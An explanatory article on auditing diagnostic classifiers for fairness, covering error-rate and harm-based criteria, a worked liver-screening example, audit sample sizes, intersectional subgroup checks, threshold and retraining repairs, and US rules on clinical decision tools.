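A particular gap may still be unfair. A gap may disappear after adjustment for risk factors even if the model fits the data badly, as long as the model ignores group membership. Real data also may not match a simple case such as pure covariate shift. When Pfohl and colleagues used US census data to predict who had public health insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, which rules out a pure covariate shift.

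### The harm that errors cause

If fairness depends on what happens to people, it may be a mistake to judge it by error rates or thresholds:

1. An error matters morally because of what it does to someone.
2. The same error can do more harm in one group than in another.
3. Equal error rates and equal thresholds both disregard this difference.
4. Therefore, whether an asymmetry is unfair depends on the benefits and harms that each group receives.

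In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

Loi and colleagues' principle also compares benefits and harms, but among people who are alike in the relevant features. It can still lead to equal error rates, because if every missed case is equally harmful, giving everyone with the disease the same prospects requires the same sensitivity in every group. If a missed case is twice as harmful in one group, the principle suggests a miss rate of, for example, 5% in that group and 10% in the others.

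One objection is that calling an error asymmetry unfair because it harms one group more blames the classifier for problems that started elsewhere. Hedden compares the classifier to a congestion charge, which takes a larger share of poor drivers' income. A city could keep the charge and cut taxes for people with low incomes. Similarly, if a missed diagnosis does more harm in the countryside because clinics are far apart, the obvious remedy is to open more clinics.

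But a hospital choosing a threshold usually can't open clinics. Hedden agrees that there can be good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm when no better remedy is feasible, but would not call the algorithm itself unfair. So the disagreement is largely about what to call unfair, and less about what to do. *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang 2022) proposes judging the fairness of predictions and decisions separately, because they have different aims. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) argues that policy-makers should not be left to deal with all the social harms, and that engineers have a responsibility for justice in the predictions themselves.

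A harder objection is that a group's total can hide what happens to its members. Hu discusses an example by Benjamin Eva, in which a driving-risk score is too harsh on older drivers with good credit and too lenient on other older drivers. Eva considers the score fair to older drivers because the two errors offset each other. Hu replies that this does little to help the driver with good credit. Kasy's attention to welfare within groups partly answers the objection, but someone still has to decide when a benefit to one member justifies harm to another, and how much harm.

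### Four verdicts on one screening tool

A hypothetical blood test screens for a liver disease in a city and in a rural district. It gives each person one of three scores, all calibrated in both places. Each place has 1,000 adults, 80 of whom have the disease.

| Score | City: people | City: cases | Rural: people | Rural: cases |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 350 | 7 |
| 8% | 200 | 16 | 600 | 48 |
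| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The disease is equally common in the city and the rural district, but the test gives a clear answer less often in the rural district, as in room B. The hospital considers a missed case nine times as bad as a needless referral, so it refers everyone whose estimated risk is above 10%. It could also refer only half of the high-scoring city patients, chosen by lottery, or lower the threshold for rural patients to about 5%.

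| | One 10% threshold | Lottery in the city | 5% rural threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| City cases found | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| City false alarms | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Rural cases found | 25 | 25 | 73 |
| Rural false alarms | 25 | 25 | 577 |
| All missed cases | 85 | 110 | 37 |
| All false alarms | 75 | 50 | 627 |

Only the single threshold meets the criterion of **equal errors between diagnoses**. It produces 75 false alarms and 85 missed cases, a difference that is not statistically significant under McNemar's test (p is about 0.43), while both alternatives fail the test. But the single threshold's errors balance only because the results pool the city, where false alarms outnumber missed cases, with the rural district, where the reverse is true.

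Requiring **equal error rates** rules out the single threshold, which finds 63% of the city's cases but only 31% of the rural ones. The lottery makes both error rates the same for city and rural patients, but it misses 25 more city cases without helping any rural patient. Anyone who defends equal error rates but rejects the lottery for that reason must accept that equality isn't all that matters. If only sensitivity has to be equal, the hospital could keep its city policy and refer about half of the rural patients who score 8%. That would find 25 more rural cases but cause nearly 290 more false alarms.

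**One threshold for equal risk** supports the hospital's current policy over the lottery and the lower rural threshold. The lottery sends home half of the city patients whose risk is 50%, and the lower rural threshold makes referral at 8% risk depend on where a patient lives.

**Judging by harm** requires knowing how much harm each error does in each district, which the tables don't show. If errors do the same harm in both places, the single threshold is best by this standard too. But suppose a missed case is twice as bad in the rural district as in the city, because the next rural screening visit is years away, and each false alarm counts as one unit of harm. The lower threshold would then reduce total harm in the rural district from 1,015 to 703 but raise it in the city from 320 to 360. Someone who believes in one threshold for equal risk could accept the lower rural threshold, because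 the argument for a single threshold assumes equal harms, and here the harms differ.

None of these policies makes the test more informative for rural patients. Suppose the test were improved to sort them as well as it sorts city patients, and errors were equally harmful in both places. With a single 10% threshold, the hospital would find 50 cases and raise 50 false alarms in each place. The error rates would be equal, patients with the same risk would get the same decision, and the errors would do less harm than before. But with 100 false alarms and 60 missed cases in total, the improved test would fail McNemar's test (p is about 0.002), which the original passed.

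## Designing an audit and correcting what it finds

The last example gave exact error counts for the liver test in each place. A real hospital has to estimate such counts from a limited number of patients, using reference diagnoses that may be wrong. An audit makes these estimates according to a plan, which the auditors should write before they see any results. Otherwise, they may choose the measure that makes the classifier look best.

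### The steps of an audit

1. Write down what will happen to a patient whom the classifier flags, and how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.
2. Have experts check a sample of the reference diagnoses against the original evidence, without seeing the patients' race or the classifier's answers.
3. Test the classifier on consecutive patients from the clinic that will use it, or convert results from elsewhere to that clinic's prevalence.
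4. Compare false positives with missed cases among all patients together.
5. Compare miss rates, false positive rates and calibration between patient groups named in advance.
6. Report the size of each difference with a confidence interval, and the smallest difference the audit could have detected.

The first step determines which comparison matters most in the fifth. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), which tests an audit procedure on simulated patients, works this out for several hospital tools. A patient can die within hours if a sepsis alarm misses the case, so the paper puts the miss rate first, compared at a fixed rate of alarms. For a mortality score, which informs doctors' talks with families about end-of-life care, it puts calibration first.

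Suppose a hospital wants a classifier to choose patients for a scan. One patient in 20 has the disease. The hospital considers a missed case ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan, so it flags everyone with a score above 9%. It audits the classifier on 5,800 men and 5,800 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with the disease | 290 | 290 |
| Missed cases | 58 (20%) | 87 (30%) |
| Patients without the disease | 5,510 | 5,510 |
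| False positives | 441 (8%) | 331 (6%) |

Overall there are 772 false positives and 145 missed cases, and the classifier predicts the disease 2.08 times as often as it occurs (95% confidence interval roughly 1.98 to 2.18). McNemar's test would give a very small p-value. This imbalance is not in itself a fault, because the hospital chose a threshold that favours false alarms over missed cases.

The difference between women and men is more worrying. The miss rate is 10 percentage points higher in women than in men (interval 3 to 17), and the false positive rate is 2 points lower (interval 1 to 3). The classifier flags women less readily, so the same score may mean a higher risk in women than in men.

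Some audits also compare a classifier with doctors, commonly by averaging the doctors' sensitivities and specificities, which makes the doctors look worse than they are. Suppose one doctor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%, and another has the reverse. Both averages are 75%, but under the bell-curve model used earlier, an equally skilled doctor with a threshold between theirs would reach 78% on both. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, reanalysed a well-known comparison of a skin cancer classifier with 22 dermatologists. The dermatologists did worse than the classifier when their results were averaged, but the area under a curve fitted to all 22 was 0.97, against 0.94 for the classifier.

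### How many patients an audit needs

The example used 5,800 patients per group for a reason. If the true miss rates are m₁ and m₂, an audit has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level when each group contains about

n = 7.85 × [m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂)] / (m₁ − m₂)²

patients with the disease. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For miss rates of 20% and 30%, n is 7.85 × 0.37/0.01, or about 290. At a prevalence of 5%, finding 290 cases takes 290/0.05 = 5,800 patients per group. Telling 20% from 25% would take about 1,090 cases, or nearly 22,000 patients per group.

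The hospital could audit fewer patients by gathering the cases separately, for instance from several years of records, because patients without the disease add nothing to the estimate of a miss rate. It would then need 290 cases per group and perhaps a few hundred other patients. However, the records contain only diagnosed cases, which may be the easiest to detect.

Few studies have groups this large once they combine several traits. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, October 2026) used records from a Boston hospital to test models that predict death in intensive care. It divided 4,400 test cases into 30 groups by combination of ethnicity, sex and insurance. The median group had 45.5 patients and 5 deaths. Audits of diagnostic models have the same sample size problem.

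Among Black women whose insurance fell under "Other", the model identified two of five deaths, a sensitivity of 40% (95% interval 12% to 77%). Among those with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, it identified 17 of 18. An exact test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.02, which is weak evidence given the 435 possible pairwise comparisons among 30 intersections. Al Noman and colleagues acknowledge that the 40% is imprecise, yet their main analysis still includes any group with 100 patients and five deaths. The whole test set contains only 494 deaths, so even a comparison of men with women could not have 290 deaths in each group.

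Their false positive rates are more reliable, since most patients survived. In the ethnic category "Other", four larger intersections had false positive rates from 21% to 37%, each based on at least 90 survivors. The category's overall rate of 28% does not show this variation.

Dividing patients into more, smaller groups also makes the largest gap between groups bigger by chance. Suppose the true miss rate is 20% for everybody and an audit includes 200 people with the disease. If they are split into two groups of 100, the observed miss rates will differ by about 4.5 percentage points on average. With four groups of 50, the average gap between the highest and lowest rates rises to about 12 points.

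Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, checked for this in a model that predicts strokes. The gap in sensitivity was 1.8 points by race, 3.2 by gender and 9.4 across combinations of the two. When they assigned people to groups at random, they got gaps of comparable size. An auditor can run the same check by shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often the largest gap is at least as large as the real one.

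### What a clean audit can mean

Roy and colleagues point out that an audit may find no disparity because none exists, because the auditors examined the wrong features, or because the groups were too small. The printed result looks the same in all three cases.

They tested this by planting disparities in simulated data, using three populations for each of 16 diseases, or 48 runs in total. One part of their audit looks for the cause of a gap. It replaces a disadvantaged group's values on "proxy" features, which are related to group membership, with a reference group's averages, and measures how much the predictions change. With the right features, it correctly identified the situation in all 144 tests, which covered a faulty model, unreliable labels and no planted disparity.

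When Roy and colleagues gave it unrelated features, it failed to identify the faulty model in any of 48 runs. It reported no material disparity in 36 and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12. It could give only one answer, so when the model and the labels were both at fault, it identified the model in 21 runs and the labels in 27. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in a real hospital, where nobody knows the right features in advance and several causes may act at once.

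Another part of the procedure monitors for gaps that open after a hospital starts using a classifier. At the middle of three alarm settings, it detected 40 of 48 planted changes, after an average delay of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. Seven of the eight misses came from one simulated population, and all 27 false alarms came from another. A hospital that copied its alarm setting from elsewhere could therefore miss changes or get false alarms, depending on its patients.

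The third reading, that the groups were too small, applies to age in these simulations. The largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease. But Roy and colleagues calculate that the smallest age group had too few cases to reliably detect a gap smaller than about 33 points. They recommend reporting this minimum beside every result. It is only a rough guide, because the difference between patients with and without a disability was smaller than the stated minimum but still significant for all 16 diseases. One reason may be that the minimum is based only on sensitivity, while the test also uses false positive rates.

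### Searching for groups nobody named

Neher and Wolfson's "unfairness tree" searches for affected groups that the auditors didn't name in advance. It splits patients repeatedly, perhaps first by age and then by blood pressure within one age group.

To choose a split, the method sorts patients by one characteristic and compares two running totals, the share of all outcomes and the share of all predicted risk. If patients under 60 account for 20% of the deaths in a study but 35% of the predicted deaths, the gap at age 60 is 15 percentage points. The method finds the largest gap for each characteristic, then shuffles the patients 500 times to estimate how often chance would produce a gap that large (the p-value). After correcting for the number of characteristics, it splits on the one with the smallest p-value, and it stops when none is significant.

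Because the method compares shares, it can't detect a lean that affects everybody equally. If a model doubled every patient's risk, those under 60 would still account for 35% of the predicted deaths. The tree can therefore supplement the overall comparison in step four but can't replace it.

Treatment can also make a model seem to overestimate risk. If doctors treat the patients it rates as high risk and the treatment works, those patients do better than predicted. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate what would have happened without the treatment. When that estimate comes from ordinary hospital records, it can be wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons the records don't show.

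In simulations with 1,000 patients, the tree made a false split 4.8% of the time when the model was well calibrated, close to the intended 5%. It made at least one split in 94% of runs with large miscalibration. With small miscalibration, it identified the characteristics responsible only 6% of the time. The simulations tested the tree only on calibration, so nobody yet knows how reliably it finds differences in miss rates.

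Neher and Wolfson also applied the tree method to six models that predict death after a heart attack, using data on 30,510 patients from a trial in the early 1990s. The models performed similarly overall, with areas under the ROC curve of about 0.78 to 0.82. For one model, the tree found a group of 5,013 patients whose risk was underestimated. These patients were treated outside the United States, had slow relief after treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease, a combination few auditors would have named in advance. Many of the patterns held up in a separate fifth of the data, especially for groups of at least 50 patients. Checking the patterns on separate data is essential because the tree selects groups for their large gaps, and some of those gaps will be partly due to chance.

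### Moving thresholds and correcting scores

The easiest repair is to move the threshold, which needs no retraining. In the hospital example, the bell-curve model gives a d′ of 2.25 for men and 2.08 for women, so the scores are slightly worse at separating women with the disease from women without it. Most of the gap in miss rates, however, comes from the threshold. A score of 9% corresponds to a true risk of about 9% in men but about 13% in women. The hospital could lower the threshold for women in either of two ways.

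| Threshold for women | Missed cases, of 290 | False positives, of 5,510 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current: score of 9%, true risk of about 13% | 87 | 331 |
| True risk of 9%, as for men | 67 | 489 |
| Same miss rate as men | 58 | 595 |

Correcting the scores so that a score of 9% corresponds to a 9% risk for women too would find 20 more cases and add 158 false alarms, or about eight per extra case. The hospital accepts up to ten, so this repair is worthwhile. Equalising the miss rates would find another nine cases but add another 106 false alarms, which is more than eleven per extra case. A hospital might still do this if it values equal miss rates for their own sake, but if it considers only the harm of the errors, it would stop at the second row.

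Both repairs require the hospital to know each patient's sex when it applies the threshold, and to decide what to do if the record doesn't state it. The practical and legal difficulties are greater with race. Roy and colleagues say separate thresholds need explicit legal, ethical and clinical oversight.

Their simulations also show that better calibration doesn't guarantee more equal error rates. Setting a separate threshold for each insurance group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, reducing the average gap from 51 points to 22. Recalibrating the scores within each group improved calibration in 33 of the 48 runs, but narrowed the gap in only 19 and widened it in 28.

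If the problem is that the disease is rarer in the clinic than in the training data, the hospital can correct every score with one formula:

new odds = old odds × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)].

Here π is the prevalence, and the odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. In the earlier example of a balanced test set and a clinic with 5% prevalence, the formula divides the odds by 19, so a score of 66% becomes a risk of about 9%. The hospital gets the same labels whether it corrects the scores and keeps its 9% threshold or leaves the scores alone and raises the threshold to 66%.

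The correction assumes that patients with the disease look the same in both places, and it needs the right prevalence. If clinicians had missed 30% of cases, the records would show a prevalence of 3.5% instead of 5%. The formula would then turn a score of 66% into a risk of under 7%, and the clinic would wrongly stop flagging those patients.

### Retraining and collecting data

Moving a threshold can't help a group in which the classifier recognises the disease poorly, so researchers have tried to train fairer classifiers. Zhang and colleagues compared nine such methods on chest X-rays. One of the simplest, data balancing, trains the network on images from each group equally often. No other method significantly outperformed data balancing for the group with the worst results.

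Three of the methods add a penalty during training when the scores of ill patients, or of healthy ones, differ between groups. With a large enough penalty, the networks satisfied equalized odds, but they did so by performing worse for every group, with lower areas under the ROC curve and poorer calibration. Zhang and colleagues suggest judging a classifier by its results for the worst-off group, since making results worse for the others doesn't improve that measure. They also argue that some gaps need no correction, for instance if other illnesses make X-rays of older people harder to read.

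Reweighting, which gives some patients more influence during training, had a different drawback in the intensive care study. It brought the false positive rate close to zero in every group, but typical sensitivity fell to between 15% and 45% across ethnic groups, compared with 70% to 96% for the original model and the other repairs. Al Noman and colleagues note that accuracy and the area under the ROC curve still looked good. If the reweighted model still ranked patients well by risk, a lower threshold might have identified many of the deaths it missed, but the study compared all the methods at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

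Collecting new data may help more than new training methods, if developers know whose data to collect. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues propose a measure called AEquity to guide that choice in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025). It uses a sample of 1,024 chest X-rays, half from Black patients and half from White patients, to estimate how hard each group's images are for a model to learn. The result indicates whether to collect equal numbers from both groups or concentrate on one.

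Across nine findings, the guided selection reduced the gap in the area under the ROC curve (AUC) between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%. Not all of these gaps narrowed because of real improvements. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 in Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 in White patients. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, the AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 in Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 in White patients, but this still counts as a 29% reduction in bias.

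The benefit was also smaller with a larger network. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended the dataset's existing mix of patients, so nothing changed. Results for Black patients clearly improved only for pneumonia, from 0.771 to 0.784. Guided collection looks more promising than the penalties that Zhang and colleagues tested. But developers should report each group's results before and after, because the gap can narrow even when results get worse for everyone.

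AEquity can also help developers choose what to predict, by comparing how similar the high-risk patients in each group are under different targets. Black and White patients rated as high risk differed significantly on this measure when the target was health costs, but not when it was the number of chronic illnesses.

### What the rules require

US law forbids discrimination through diagnostic software but sets no limit on differences in error rates. The federal regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, these programmes have also had to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using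 those tools.

The text in force in July 2026 specifies no fairness criterion, sample size or acceptable gap. It may also leave out some tools that need checking. A network that infers race or sex from an X-ray has no input that directly measures either, so a hospital might conclude that it needn't identify the network, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to its use.

According to Gulamali and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency stress in their guidance that datasets should represent the intended patients. They say the EU AI Act requires tests for bias and includes specific provisions on how developers manage data.

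American hospitals are about to lose one source of information for their audits. Since January 2025, certified health record software has had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These include the tool's intended patients, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. A rule published on 28 October 2026 removes this "model card" requirement (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026).

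*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. The disclosure requirement therefore still applies in early December. Once it lapses, a hospital that wants a developer's figures will have to ask for them, preferably before it signs the contract.
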